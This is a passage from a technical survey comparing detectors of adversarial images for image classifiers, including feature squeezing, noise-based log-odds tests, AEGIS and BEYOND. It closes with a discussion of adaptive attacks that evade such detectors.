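with the sum over the classes c. The detector needs no training and no adversarial examples. Against C&W attacks that aimed for any wrong label, it reached these AUCs:

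| Transformation | CIFAR-10 (a 32-layer network) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flip | 97.6% | 96.6% |
| Zooming in by 5% | 97.4% | 96.4% |
| Gamma correction (a change in the brightness curve) | 95.4% | 94.1% |

Averaging the scores of several transformations, or taking the largest, did about as well as using a single transformation. Bahat and colleagues see the score's simplicity as a strength, because a detector with no trained part gives an attacker less to exploit.

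They also found PGD much easier to detect than C&W. Feature squeezing showed the opposite pattern, since BIM, which is close to PGD, was among the hardest attacks for it to catch. The transformations probably explain the difference. A squeezer has to erase the perturbation, which gets harder as the perturbation grows, whereas a flip moves the perturbation away from the pixels the attacker computed it for, whatever its size.

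The simplest detector from Nesti and colleagues uses the two-way version of this comparison. Their fuller design adds a vote and a "defense perturbation", which is meant to expose adversarial examples that survive the transformation.

### Random noise and the direction of the change

Random noise often fails to restore the right label to an attacked image, so in *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) instead measured how noise shifts the logits. On an attacked image, the shift tends to be towards the true class, even when the wrong class stays ahead, while on a clean image it has no particular direction.

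Their test has five steps:

1. Let y be the label that the classifier gives the image x, and z any other class. Compute the log-odds f_yz(x), the logit of z minus the logit of y. This is negative, because y won.
2. Add random noise η to the image and see how far the log-odds move: g_yz(x, η) = f_yz(x + η) − f_yz(x). A positive value means that the noise favoured z.
3. Standardise the result by subtracting the mean μ_yz and dividing by the standard deviation σ_yz. Both come from adding noise to clean training images of class y.
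4. Average the standardised value over many draws of noise.
5. Flag the image if the average reaches the threshold τ_yz for any class z.

The third step is needed because the network confuses some pairs of classes more easily than others. A shift from dog towards cat may be ordinary under noise, while an equal shift towards aeroplane would be suspicious.

In the earlier example, the classifier calls a cat a dog, giving cat a probability of 0.05 and dog 0.92. The log-odds of cat against dog are therefore ln(0.05/0.92) = −2.91. If they average −1.71 under noise, they have shifted by 1.20. If clean dog pictures shift towards cat by 0.20 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.40, the standardised shift is (1.20 − 0.20)/0.40 = 2.5, and a detector with a threshold of 2 flags the picture. The average log-odds under noise are still negative, so a test that only compared labels would probably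 have missed it.

Roth and colleagues tested this with PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet. Across three CIFAR-10 networks, the test detected between 93.8% and 99.1% of attacked images, with false positive rates between 0.2% and 1.4%. On five ImageNet networks, it detected at least 99.6%, with false positive rates between 0.3% and 1.9%. It was somewhat weaker against C&W on CIFAR-10, detecting 91.6% with a false positive rate of 4.8%.

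Kalita and Singh's noise-only consistency score did far worse against PGD than Roth and colleagues' score. The two experiments used different networks and amounts of noise, but the difference in how the scores are computed probably matters more. Roth and colleagues measured the shift in each class's logit and averaged it over hundreds of noisy copies, so they could detect a small shift in a consistent direction that labels and top probabilities can miss.

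The direction of the shift can also help identify the correct label, which most detectors cannot do. Roth and colleagues trained a small classifier on the standardised shifts of attacked images and used it to relabel the images that the test flagged. For their best CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under PGD rose from 2.6% to 92.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 96.2% to 96.0%.

The full test draws 256 noisy copies of the image for every type and strength of noise, tests the image against each combination separately, and takes a majority vote. Even one combination requires 257 forward passes. Roth and colleagues report that using a single well-chosen type of noise and fewer copies made classification about ten times as fast with little loss in performance. They used both clean and attacked images to set the thresholds, although computing the statistic requires no attacked images. *Beware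 the Black-Box* (2020) mentions later attacks that exploited flaws in the test.

### Noise combined with a test attack

Roth and colleagues found that attacked CIFAR-10 images were farther from the nearest decision boundary than clean ones, at 0.37 versus 0.27 on average. Unusual closeness to a boundary therefore doesn't explain why noise reveals adversarial examples.

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, tested images for two properties of clean images. A clean image usually keeps its label under random noise, yet an attack can change the label in a few steps because the image is close to the decision boundary. They expected adversarial images to lack one property or the other. An ordinary attack stops where noise still changes the output a lot. An attacker who wants the image to withstand noise has to push it deeper into the region of the wrong class,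 and a further attack then needs many steps to move it out.

The detector therefore makes three measurements:

- the L1 distance between the class probabilities with and without Gaussian noise
- the number of PGD steps needed to turn the image into a chosen other class
- the number of PGD steps needed to turn it into any other class.

It flags the image if any of the three measurements is above its threshold. On ImageNet, Yu and colleagues allowed up to 200 steps for the second measurement and 1,000 for the third. Each step needs a gradient as well as a forward pass, so the detector needs far more computation than one that only compares views. A clean ImageNet image took about five seconds, and the third measurement took over 90% of that time.

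Against an attacker who did not know about the detector, they compared it with feature squeezing on ImageNet at an FPR of 5%:

| Attack and budget | Feature squeezing | Yu and colleagues' detector |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 0.03 | 66.9% | 97.6% |
| C&W, 0.03 | 30.4% | 98.1% |
| PGD, 0.1 | 57.2% | 89.6% |
| C&W, 0.1 | 1.4% | 57.0% |

Xu and colleagues reported detection rates above 90% for C&W on ImageNet, but Yu and colleagues measured 30.4%. The original C&W attack looks for the smallest change that works, which is easier for feature squeezing to detect. Yu and colleagues instead used the C&W loss and let the perturbation grow up to a fixed limit, which gives the wrong class a larger lead. A detection rate for "C&W" is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the perturbation.

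### AEGIS

The designs so far, apart from that of Tian and colleagues, reduce the outputs to one or a few numbers and compare them with thresholds. *AEGIS* returns to a learned decision. It makes ten random views of each image using flips, small geometric distortions, brightness changes, motion blur, JPEG compression and masks that hide part of the picture. From the eleven forward passes it computes five measures:

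- Flip score: the share of views whose label differs from that of the original.
- Inconsistency: one minus the share of views that give the most common label.
- Early-layer similarity: the cosine similarity between the original's features in an early layer and the average features of the views.
- Middle-layer similarity: the same comparison for a middle layer.
- Entropy: the average uncertainty of the class probabilities across the views, −Σ p log p for each view.

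The first two measures can give opposite results. If the original is labelled dog and all ten views are labelled cat, the flip score is 1 and the inconsistency is 0. If six views are labelled dog and the other four are spread over other classes, both measures are 0.4. The first pattern suggests an attack that the transformations reliably undo, while the second might come from an image that is hard to classify.

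A small network uses the five numbers to sort the image into one of six categories: clean, FGSM, PGD, or one of three attacks that go beyond small pixel changes. These add a conspicuous patch, distort the image's geometry, or alter attributes such as texture. The network estimates an amount of evidence e_i for each category, and the uncertainty of its answer is 6 divided by Σ(e_i + 1). The uncertainty is 1 when there is no evidence and falls as evidence accumulates. An operator can use it to decide which cases to send to a person.

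Another network, trained on attacked images, examines the input image before any views are made. This stage raised accuracy from 86.2% to 90.7%.

*AEGIS* gives results for Tiny ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with 200 classes and 64 × 64 pixel images. The AUC was 96.1% for FGSM, 94.2% for PGD, 91.0% for patches, 89.4% for altered attributes and 88.3% for geometric attacks. It may be lowest for geometric attacks because their effect doesn't depend on a precise pattern of pixel values, so a blur or a small shift disrupts it less.

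According to *AEGIS*, the network that makes the final decision was trained only on clean images, but it has to tell five kinds of attack apart. It is unclear how it could learn to do so without examples of them. If it did see attacked images in some form, the results may carry over less well to other kinds of attack.

### How the scores compare

The earlier example of the cat that the classifier calls a dog can show how the formulas differ. The table applies them to the same three views:

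| Score | 5-bit colour | Median | Non-local |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 distance (Xu and colleagues) | 0.20 | 1.36 | 0.74 |
| Drop in the original label's probability (Mekala and colleagues) | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| KL divergence, original to view (Bahat and colleagues) | 0.05 | 1.09 | 0.35 |
| Larger of the two KL divergences (Nesti and colleagues) | 0.07 | 1.59 | 0.57 |
| Shift in log-odds towards cat (Roth and colleagues, before standardising) | 1.21 | 4.00 | 2.59 |
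| Change of label (one vote in the flip score of *AEGIS*) | no | yes | no |

All the numerical scores rank the views in the same order, so the choice between them probably matters little. Comparing labels loses the most information because it counts the non-local view as full agreement, even though the probability of dog has fallen from 92% to 55%.

The two KL divergences differ because each weights the classes by a different set of probabilities. Bahat and colleagues weight by the probabilities for the original input, where cat has only 5%. The other direction weights by the probabilities for the median-smoothed view, where cat has 71%, so the increase in cat's probability counts for much more.

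The scores diverge when the classifier is very confident. Suppose the probability of dog is 99.99% on the original and 99% on a view, with the rest on cat. The L1 distance is then 0.02 and the KL divergence about 0.01, so the two predictions look nearly identical by either measure. But the log-odds shift by 4.6, more than in any row of the example. PGD often produces this kind of confidence, which may help explain why Roth and colleagues' test caught at least 93.8% of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 while feature squeezing caught 55% of BIM attacks.

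However, log-odds can also shift a lot on clean images that the model classifies very confidently, even when the prediction stays the same. Without the standardisation for each pair of classes, a single threshold on the raw shift would probably raise many false alarms.

### Number of passes and strength of the transformation

The designs range from two forward passes to more than a thousand:

| Design | Views | Forward passes per image | What the operator must set or train |
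|---|---|---|---|
| Bahat and colleagues | one flip, zoom or brightness change | 2 | one threshold |
| Nesti and colleagues, simplest version | one transformed copy | 2 | one threshold |
| Xu and colleagues | two or three squeezed copies | 3 or 4 | one threshold, from clean images |
| *AEGIS* | ten random views | 11, plus two further networks | both networks, at least one of them on attacked images |
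| Tian and colleagues | many rotations and shifts | 1 plus the number of rotations and shifts | a network that reads the outputs |
| Mekala and colleagues | 60 strengths of one transformation | 61 | 60 cutoffs, from clean images |
| Roth and colleagues | 256 copies for each type and strength of noise | at least 257 | statistics for each pair of classes, and thresholds from clean and attacked images |
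| Yu and colleagues | one noisy copy and a test attack | up to about 1,200, nearly all with gradients | three thresholds |

BEYOND, with 51 passes, falls between *AEGIS* and the design of Mekala and colleagues. The table's order is not a ranking by quality, since each group chose its own attacks, budgets and networks. A detector using a flip and two passes did well against C&W, while one using 60 rotations missed a fifth of FGSM attacks.

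The choice of transformation can matter more than the number of passes. Xu and colleagues' results for colour depth on CIFAR-10 show both ways of failing the requirements of Liu and colleagues: a transformation can be too mild to remove the perturbation, or strong enough to disturb clean inputs. In each row, the threshold is the score that at most 5% of the clean calibration images exceeded:

| Colour depth | Threshold (maximum possible score 2) | Attacks detected |
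|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 0.3301 | 30.9% |
| 4 bits | 0.7930 | 44.6% |
| 3 bits | 1.7822 | 40.9% |
| 2 bits | 1.9967 | 2.2% |
| 1 bit | 1.9997 | 1.3% |

Reducing images to five bits barely changes the classifier's predictions on clean images, but many adversarial perturbations survive. Reducing them to one bit completely changes the predictions on so many clean images that the threshold has to be set just below the maximum score, and almost no attack can exceed that threshold. Because the operator sets the threshold to hold the FPR steady, a transformation that is too strong causes missed attacks rather than extra false alarms. With median smoothing, likewise, enlarging the window from 2 × 2 to 3 × 3 pixels raised the threshold from 1.13 to 1.94 and cut detection from 83.6% to 48.6%.

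The best strength depends on the images and the network. For MNIST, a colour depth of one bit worked best, detecting 90.3% of attacks. Most pixels in a handwritten digit are close to black or white, so rounding them to those values removes even a large perturbation and leaves the digit intact. For ImageNet, three bits worked best, detecting 75.1% of attacks.

Noise strength needs the same adjustment. Yu and colleagues chose the strongest noise that had little effect on predictions for clean images. Its standard deviation was 0.1 for their ImageNet network but only 0.01 for their CIFAR-10 network. They advise against using their detector when predictions for clean images are this sensitive to noise.

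## BEYOND: comparing an image with 50 views of itself

BEYOND, short for "Be Your Own Neighborhood", compares the views in a second model instead of in the classifier under attack. In 2022, He and colleagues posted the design, and they published it in 2024. Some earlier detectors compared an image with its nearest neighbours in a stored collection of images, and several needed adversarial examples for setup. BEYOND uses transformed copies of the image as its neighbours, so it needs no stored collection, and an operator can set its thresholds with clean images alone.

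The second model is self-supervised, meaning that most of its training used no labels. He and colleagues chose SimSiam, a method that trains a network to compute similar representations (lists of numbers that describe an image) for altered copies of the same picture. They reasoned that an attacker can easily move the representation of one image to the wrong region, but will struggle to also move the representations of all its views.

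### The steps

The self-supervised model has a shared feature extractor and two heads. The classification head is a single layer that turns the features into a label, and He and colleagues trained it with the extractor frozen. The representation head has three layers and turns the features into a representation.

1. The classifier labels the original image.
2. The detector makes 50 views by combining horizontal flips, crops, colour jitter (small changes to brightness, contrast and colour) and conversion to greyscale.
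3. The self-supervised model processes the original and the views. This gives 50 labels, one for each view, and 51 representations.
4. The label count is the number of views whose label matches the classifier's label for the original.
5. The similarity count is the number of views whose representation is close to that of the original. Closeness here means a cosine similarity above a cutoff. Cosine similarity is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
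6. The detector rejects the image if either count is below its threshold.

SimSiam's training uses the same four transformations, so the model should give a clean image and its views similar representations. He et al. fixed the random seed so that BEYOND would not benefit from randomness, which can make a defence look stronger than it is. They used 50 views because adding more helped little. Each check takes 51 passes through the self-supervised model, one for the image and one for each view, in addition to the classifier's own pass.

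The fifth step of the published algorithm is reversed. It adds one to the similarity count for each view whose cosine similarity to the image is *below* the cutoff, and the detector then rejects images with a low count. As written, the detector would accept an image whose views were all far from it and reject one whose views were all close. The accompanying description and the 2022 version have the same error. But He and colleagues' workflow summary and project page both describe flagging images with poor similarity, as their theory requires, so the sensible reading is to count the views above the cutoff.

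The sixth step affects the FPR. If each test alone flags 5% of clean images, the two together flag between 5% and 10%, depending on how many images fail both. He and colleagues set the thresholds for an FPR of 5%. For the combined rate to stay at 5%, each test usually has to flag fewer clean images than it could alone.

### Why there are two tests

An example with invented numbers shows how the tests complement each other. Suppose an image needs at least 30 matching labels and 35 close representations to pass:

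| Image | Matching labels | Close representations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean dog, which both models label dog | 47 | 48 | accepted |
| Attacked cat that only the classifier labels dog | 4 | 46 | rejected on labels |
| Attacked cat that both models label dog | 37 | 21 | rejected on similarity |
| Clean dog that the second model labels deer | 8 | 47 | rejected, a false alarm |

In the second row, the perturbation has little effect on the self-supervised model. The representations stay close, but the labels differ from the classifier's. In the third row, the perturbation also fools the self-supervised model. Many views keep the wrong label, but the views weaken the perturbation by different amounts, so their representations move away from that of the original.

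The second row also shows a difference in the label test. The earlier designs compare one model's outputs on an image and its copies, whereas BEYOND compares the classifier's label for the original with another model's labels for the views. A disagreement may therefore mean only that the attack does not carry over to the second model, which would be visible without any transformations. He and colleagues do not report how well BEYOND would do if it compared only the two models' labels for the untransformed image. They do report that it still detects many attacks that also target the second model's labels, and they conclude that it does not depend on attacks transferring poorly.

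The fourth row is a bigger problem when the second model is much less accurate than the classifier:

| Images | Classifier accuracy | Self-supervised model accuracy | Minimum disagreement on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.53% | 90.74% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.34% | 66.04% | 9.3% |
| ImageNet | 80.86% | 68.30% | 12.6% |

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of small images as CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes. The last column is the difference between the two accuracies. At least that share of clean images must be ones the classifier gets right and the other model gets wrong. On ImageNet, the label threshold has to let most of these images through to keep the FPR at 5%, which makes it easier for attacked images to pass too.

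Yun and colleagues point out that BEYOND also depends on a good self-supervised model for the kind of image being checked. Such models are available for everyday photographs, but an operator working with, say, medical scans may have to train one.

### Why an attacked image should be further from its views

He and colleagues support the similarity test with a first-order argument, which treats the effect of a small change to an image as linear. Let f(x) be the representation of a clean image x, δ the attacker's perturbation, and W a transformation such as a crop.

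1. The attack moves the representation of the image from f(x) to about f(x) + s, where s = ∇f(x)δ.
2. The transformation acts on the image and the perturbation alike, so the attacked view is Wx + Wδ. Its representation is about f(Wx) + ∇f(Wx)Wδ.
3. Because of its training, the model gives x and Wx similar representations, so f(Wx) ≈ f(x). If the gradients also match, the attacked view's representation is about f(x) + m, where m = ∇f(x)Wδ.
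4. The attacked image and its view are therefore separated by s − m. The length of this difference is at least ‖s‖ − ‖m‖.

For a clean image, the distance is only the small difference between f(x) and f(Wx). If the transformation weakens the perturbation enough, ‖m‖ is well below ‖s‖, and the attacked image is further from its view than a clean image is from its own.

Suppose the distance for a clean image is 0.5 and the attack moves the representation by 4. If the transformation reduces the perturbation's effect to 1.5, the attacked image and its view are at least 2.5 apart, five times the clean distance. If it reduces the effect only to 3.8, the guaranteed distance is 0.2, which is less than the clean distance, so the attacked image may not stand out.

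The actual distance can be much larger than the lower bound. If s and m both have length 4 but are at right angles, the lower bound is 0 and the actual distance is about 5.7. The BEYOND paper then treats the lower bound as the distance itself, which understates the effect of transformations that change the direction of the shift without shrinking it.

The argument rests on four assumptions:

- The perturbation has a linear effect on the representation. He and colleagues do not test this. Dziedzic and Krishnan found much more curvature around attacked images than around clean ones, though in ordinary classifiers, so a linear approximation may be least accurate where the argument needs it.
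- The attack moves the representation much further than random noise would. The attacker computed the perturbation for the classifier, so it has to affect a different model as well. He and colleagues rely on earlier work on attacks that transfer between models. Their plots of attacked images and their views give some visual support.
- The transformation barely changes the representation of a clean image, or the gradient there. Self-supervised training directly encourages the first part. He and colleagues do not test the second.
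- The transformation weakens the perturbation's effect. They cite earlier work for this and test a related condition on 1,000 attacked images.

The third assumption is also in tension with the similarity test. If the model gave every image near x, including the attacked one, the same representation as its views, the attacked image would be no further from its views than a clean one, and the test would fail. The detector therefore needs a model that gives natural images, but not attacked ones, representations close to those of their views. Ordinary self-supervised training may well produce such a model because it uses only natural images, but training the model to be consistent on attacked images too could make it a worse detector.

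The argument uses ordinary distance, but the detector uses cosine similarity. The two are equivalent when all representations have the same length. Otherwise, a shift that changes only a representation's length would increase the distance but leave the cosine similarity at 1.

### Which transformations work best

He and colleagues derived a criterion for choosing transformations. Let C be the self-supervised model with its classification head, and suppose that it classifies the clean view Wx correctly with full confidence. The attack then moves its class probabilities away from the right answer by about ∇C(Wx)Wδ. If the length of this change is below √2/2, the true class must still have the highest probability. The limit corresponds to two classes tied at 50% each. For any perturbation whose Euclidean length is at most ε, the change stays within the limit if

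‖∇C(Wx)W‖₂ ≤ √2/(2ε).

The left side is the most that a perturbation of length 1 could change the probabilities after the transformation. A smaller value therefore puts a tighter limit on the effect of any perturbation, not just the one the attacker chose.

They attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with PGD at 8/255 and counted how often each transformation met the criterion:

| Transformation | Share of images meeting the criterion |
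|---|---|
| Rotation | 99.9% |
| Crop, resize, horizontal flip and colour jitter combined | 99.7% |
| Colour jitter | 99.0% |
| Resize | 74.0% |
| Crop | 40.7% |
| Greyscale | 40.6% |
| Horizontal flip | 25.9% |
| Vertical flip | 25.9% |

Rotation meets the criterion most often, but BEYOND does not use it. Three of the four transformations BEYOND uses meet the criterion less than half the time when applied alone. However, each view combines several transformations, so the closest entry in the table is the combination, which meets the criterion 99.7% of the time.

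The low score for flips seems to conflict with Bahat and colleagues' result that one horizontal flip detected C&W attacks on CIFAR-10 with an AUC of 97.6%. Much of the difference arises because the criterion is based only on the worst perturbation of a given size. A flip rearranges the pixels without changing the length of any perturbation, so multiplying by W cannot reduce the left side of the inequality. But the attacker computed the perturbation for the original arrangement, so after a flip it probably has much less effect than the worst perturbation of the same size.

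The threshold in this test was also far too lenient to guarantee anything. In the derivation, ε is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, but elsewhere He and colleagues use 8/255 as a limit on the change to each pixel value. Across the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes of that size can add up to a Euclidean length of 1.74, about 55 times 8/255. Using 8/255 as ε gives a threshold of 22.5 instead of the correct value of about 0.41, so the percentages are best read as a ranking.

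The ranking did predict detection performance. He and colleagues compared a set of views made with high-scoring transformations with one made with low-scoring ones, and measured the AUC on CIFAR-10:

| Views | FGSM | PGD | C&W | AutoAttack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour jitter, resize, rotation | 97.11% | 96.55% | 98.15% | 96.56% | 97.09% |
| Greyscale, both flips, crop | 92.44% | 91.36% | 94.70% | 91.87% | 92.59% |

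The gap of 4.5 points means that with the weaker set, a random clean image gets a more suspicious score than a random attacked one about 7.4% of the time, about two and a half times as often as with the stronger set (2.9%). Still, transformations that usually failed the criterion detected most attacks. The high-scoring set also did no better than BEYOND's usual views, which had AUCs of 97.17% for FGSM, 96.48% for PGD and 98.22% for C&W in a separate test with the same self-supervised method.

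Views that change the content of the picture work less well. BEYOND's average AUC was 99.13% with the usual views, but about 95% with Cutmix, which pastes part of another image into the picture, and 89–90% with Mixup, which blends two whole images. These views move the representations of clean images too, so clean and attacked images become harder to tell apart. Both methods worked slightly better with settings that mixed in less of the second image.

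### Detection results

In the main comparison on CIFAR-10, the target was ResNet-110, a 110-layer classifier. FGSM had a budget of 0.05 and PGD a budget of 0.02. The attacker did not know about the detector. He and colleagues report these AUCs:

| Detector | FGSM | PGD | C&W | AutoAttack | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEYOND | 98.89% | 99.28% | 99.20% | 99.16% | 99.27% |
| Latent Neighborhood Graph, trained on all the attacks | 99.88% | 91.39% | 89.74% | 84.03% | 98.82% |
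| Latent Neighborhood Graph, trained on C&W only | 98.51% | 63.14% | | 58.47% | 94.71% |
| Yu and colleagues' detector | 84.51% | 58.59% | 91.02% | 53.55% | 95.82% |

Latent Neighborhood Graph links an image to stored clean and adversarial examples and trains a network to classify the resulting graph. It does best against FGSM when trained on that attack, but much worse against PGD and AutoAttack when not trained on them. BEYOND avoids this problem because it is never trained on attacks. On ImageNet, with a different classifier, its AUC was 97.59% for FGSM, 96.26% for PGD and 95.46% for C&W.

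The type of budget made little difference. With AutoAttack, the AUC on CIFAR-10 was between 99.07% and 99.18% whether the budget used L∞, L2 or L1 (the sum of all the changes). On ImageNet it was between 97.14% and 97.26%.

The TPRs are less impressive. The next table gives them at an FPR of 5%, with a budget of 8/255 and the classifiers from the accuracy table above. The last four rows come from a 2022 workshop version, which lists the parts of AutoAttack separately:

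| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 91.48% | 91.96% | 76.69% |
| PGD | 82.80% | 85.90% | 89.80% |
| FGSM | 86.16% | 89.80% | 61.05% |
| AutoAttack, as reported | 93.42% | 90.90% | 84.25% |
| APGD (a version of PGD) | 83.70% | 85.50% | 90.70% |
| APGD-T (the same, aimed at a chosen class) | 98.40% | 94.80% | 90.70% |
| FAB-T (a small change, aimed at a chosen class) | 97.00% | 92.20% | 80.60% |
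| Square | 94.57% | 91.10% | 75.00% |

An AUC of 99.28% for PGD on CIFAR-10 and a TPR of 82.80% can both be correct, partly because the AUC averages the TPR over all FPRs, and FPRs from 0% to 5% are only a twentieth of that range.

But this does not account for the whole difference. At an FPR of 3%, BEYOND detected 69.50% of the PGD attacks at 8/255. Even if it had detected every attack at any FPR above 5%, its AUC could not have exceeded

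0.03 × 69.50% + 0.02 × 82.80% + 0.95 × 100% = 98.7%.

The 99.28% must therefore come from an easier test. It used a different classifier and a budget of 0.02 (about 5/255), so the attacker could change each pixel value only about two-thirds as much. The results don't show which difference mattered more.

FGSM on ImageNet follows a different pattern. The AUC of 97.59% came from the larger budget, 0.05, while the 61.05% came from a budget of 8/255 (0.031) and a different classifier. A large one-step perturbation may disturb the self-supervised model more, making it easier to detect. That model's low accuracy on ImageNet may also contribute, since it weakens the label test. If the test included attacks that failed to change the classifier's answer, many of those images would have looked consistent, which would also have lowered the TPR.

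The AutoAttack row is the average of the four rows below it. On CIFAR-10, for example, 83.70%, 98.40%, 97.00% and 94.57% average 93.42%. Averaging is easier for the defence than AutoAttack's usual rule, which counts an attack as successful if any of the four components succeeds. An attacker who used only the component that BEYOND detects least often would face a detection rate of 83.70% on CIFAR-10 and 75.00% on ImageNet. The rate would be the same or lower if the attacker ran all four on the same images and could submit whichever result got past BEYOND.

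### Results from other groups

Yun and colleagues include BEYOND in their comparison, but their AUCs for it are identical to those He and colleagues published, so they do not independently confirm the results. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports much weaker CIFAR-10 results for BEYOND, measured by F1 score. This score combines the TPR with precision, the share of flagged inputs that are real attacks, and is high only when both are high.

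With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the detection rates He and colleagues report at an FPR of 5% would give F1 scores of about 0.88 for PGD and 0.95 for Square. *Provable Adversarial Detection* reports lower F1 scores for BEYOND, with 0.70 for PGD and 0.57 for Square on ResNet-18 (a smaller relative of ResNet-110), and 0.80 and 0.61 on a vision transformer. Under the same assumptions, the ResNet-18 scores correspond to detecting about 57% of PGD attacks and 42% of Square attacks. Feature squeezing scored 0.71 and 0.85 on ResNet-18, roughly matching BEYOND on PGD and clearly beating it on Square.

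Detectors often score lower when other groups test them as baselines than in the papers that introduced them, because the results depend on the attack settings and on how carefully each group tunes the detector. The detection rate that Yu and colleagues reported for their detector against PGD on ImageNet implies an AUC of at least 92.7%, but He and colleagues measured 86.00% for the same detector. The much lower scores for BEYOND may have a similar cause, but they are still a reason not to expect AUCs of 99% in a new setting.

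### Other self-supervised models

He and colleagues replaced SimSiam with four other self-supervised models. The last column averages the AUCs for seven attacks on CIFAR-10:

| Self-supervised method | FGSM | PGD | C&W | Average of seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 98.54% | 98.26% | 99.25% | 99.0% |
| SimSiam | 97.17% | 96.48% | 98.22% | 98.0% |
| BYOL | 97.22% | 94.60% | 98.38% | 97.6% |
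| SwAV | 96.29% | 94.81% | 97.62% | 97.2% |
| DeepCluster v2 | 92.68% | 89.28% | 95.32% | 94.3% |

The first three methods train the model to give views of the same picture similar representations. SwAV and DeepCluster v2 instead group pictures into clusters and train the model to place each picture near the centre of its cluster. He and colleagues attribute the lower scores of these two methods to this difference, because BEYOND compares an image directly with its views. The scores fit their explanation of how the detector works, although SwAV is close behind BYOL. The gaps between scores were smaller on CIFAR-100, and SimSiam and BYOL performed almost identically on ImageNet.

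MoCo v3 did best on both CIFAR sets, but He and colleagues kept SimSiam because its trained weights were easier to obtain. They also take MoCo v3's results as evidence that BEYOND works with different architectures, since MoCo v3 used a vision transformer and the others used convolutional networks. This evidence is uncertain because the caption to their results lists all the CIFAR models as ResNet-18, a convolutional network.

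### Adding BEYOND to an adversarially trained classifier

He and colleagues also added BEYOND to four adversarially trained classifiers and tested them on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack. BEYOND raised the robust accuracy of the most robust classifier from 66.20% to 84.40%. Robust accuracy for the other three rose from 62.20–64.70% to 81.30–83.80%.

These gains imply what share of successful attacks BEYOND caught. Against the most robust classifier, AutoAttack succeeded on 33.80% of images. BEYOND can raise robust accuracy only by flagging some of these images, so the gain of 18.20 points means it caught 54% of the successful attacks. For the other three classifiers, it caught between 48% and 54%. These rates are far below the 93.42% detection rate on an ordinary classifier. A perturbation that fools an adversarially trained classifier may also be more likely to fool the self-supervised model and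 to survive the transformations.

He and colleagues also report that BEYOND slightly increased accuracy on clean images, from 92.23% to 92.83% for the most robust classifier. Their measure also counts a clean image as a success if the classifier is wrong and the detector rejects it. Rejecting an image cannot correct a wrong answer, so the share of clean images classified correctly and accepted can only stay the same or fall. If BEYOND rejected 5% of the clean images in this test, the reported figures imply that the 5% comprised 2.8% that the classifier had got wrong and 2.2% that it had got right. The system would then have correctly classified and accepted about 90.0% of clean images, compared with 92.23% classified correctly without the detector.

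## What happens when the attacker knows about the detector

Most of the detection rates reported so far come from attacks designed only to fool the classifier. As a side effect, these attacks produce images whose predicted labels tend to change when the images are transformed. The same detectors may catch almost none of the images from an adaptive attack, which is also designed to keep predictions consistent across the transformed copies.

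The AUC of the Mahalanobis score, which uses no views, can drop sharply when the attack also targets the score. In Kalita and Singh's tests, the score separated PGD images from clean ones with an AUC of 87.5% at 8/255. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) used the same budget but attacked both the classifier and a simplified version of the score. On CIFAR-10 the AUC was 0.55%, so nearly every attacked image scored as more normal than the clean ones, and all the successful attacks got past the detector.

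In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) evaded all ten detectors they examined by changing the attack's loss function. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, reports that almost no one tested a new defence against an adaptive attack in 2017, but nearly everyone did by 2020. They still got around all thirteen defences they selected from leading machine-learning conferences, mostly with simpler attacks than those tried in the original papers.

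An attack can fail because the defence is strong or because the attack is weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, devised a test to tell which. They modify the defended model so that every test image is certain to have an adversarial example within the budget, then run the original attack on it. If the attack often finds nothing, its failure against the real defence is poor evidence that the defence is strong. For detectors, they add a reversed version in which the attack must find an adversarial example that the detector flags. An attack that ignores the detector will usually fail one of the two versions.

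The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defences failed this test. One detector had a reported robust accuracy of 99%, but the attack used to measure it did not take the detector into account. When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced it with an attack that passed the test, robust accuracy fell below 12%.

### The design of an adaptive attack

The usual design adds the attacker's two aims together. The attack looks for a perturbation within the budget that minimises

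(loss for the wrong label) + λ × (suspiciousness score),

where λ sets how much evading the detector matters compared with fooling the classifier. If the detector chooses its transformations at random, the attack averages this quantity over many random draws, so that the perturbation works on typical views and not just on one set. This is the idea behind *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, and researchers call it expectation over transformation. Some transformations, such as JPEG compression, include rounding and so have no useful gradient. For these, the attack uses a smooth approximation when it calculates gradients.

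Measured robustness depends heavily on λ, the weight the attack gives to evading the detector. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) describes a defence for CLIP, a model that links images and text, and tests it on ImageNet with three values of λ. Robust accuracy was 39.6% with λ at 0, 27.2% at 0.1, and 34.7% at 1. At 1, evading the detector counted for so much in the attack's objective that the attack fooled the model less often than at 0.1. An evaluation that tried only 0 and 1 would have overstated robust accuracy by 7.5 percentage points.

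Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues call this problem "perturbation waste" in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021). An attack wastes its budget when it makes an image look far more normal than it needs to pass the detector while the classifier still labels the image correctly. The best λ may also change during the search, in which case no fixed value works throughout.

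The Orthogonal-PGD attack pursues one objective at a time instead of optimizing a weighted sum of the classifier and detector objectives. Each step targets the detector if the classifier already gives the answer the attacker wants, and the classifier otherwise. The selective variant does only this. The orthogonal variant also removes the part of each step that would change the other objective.

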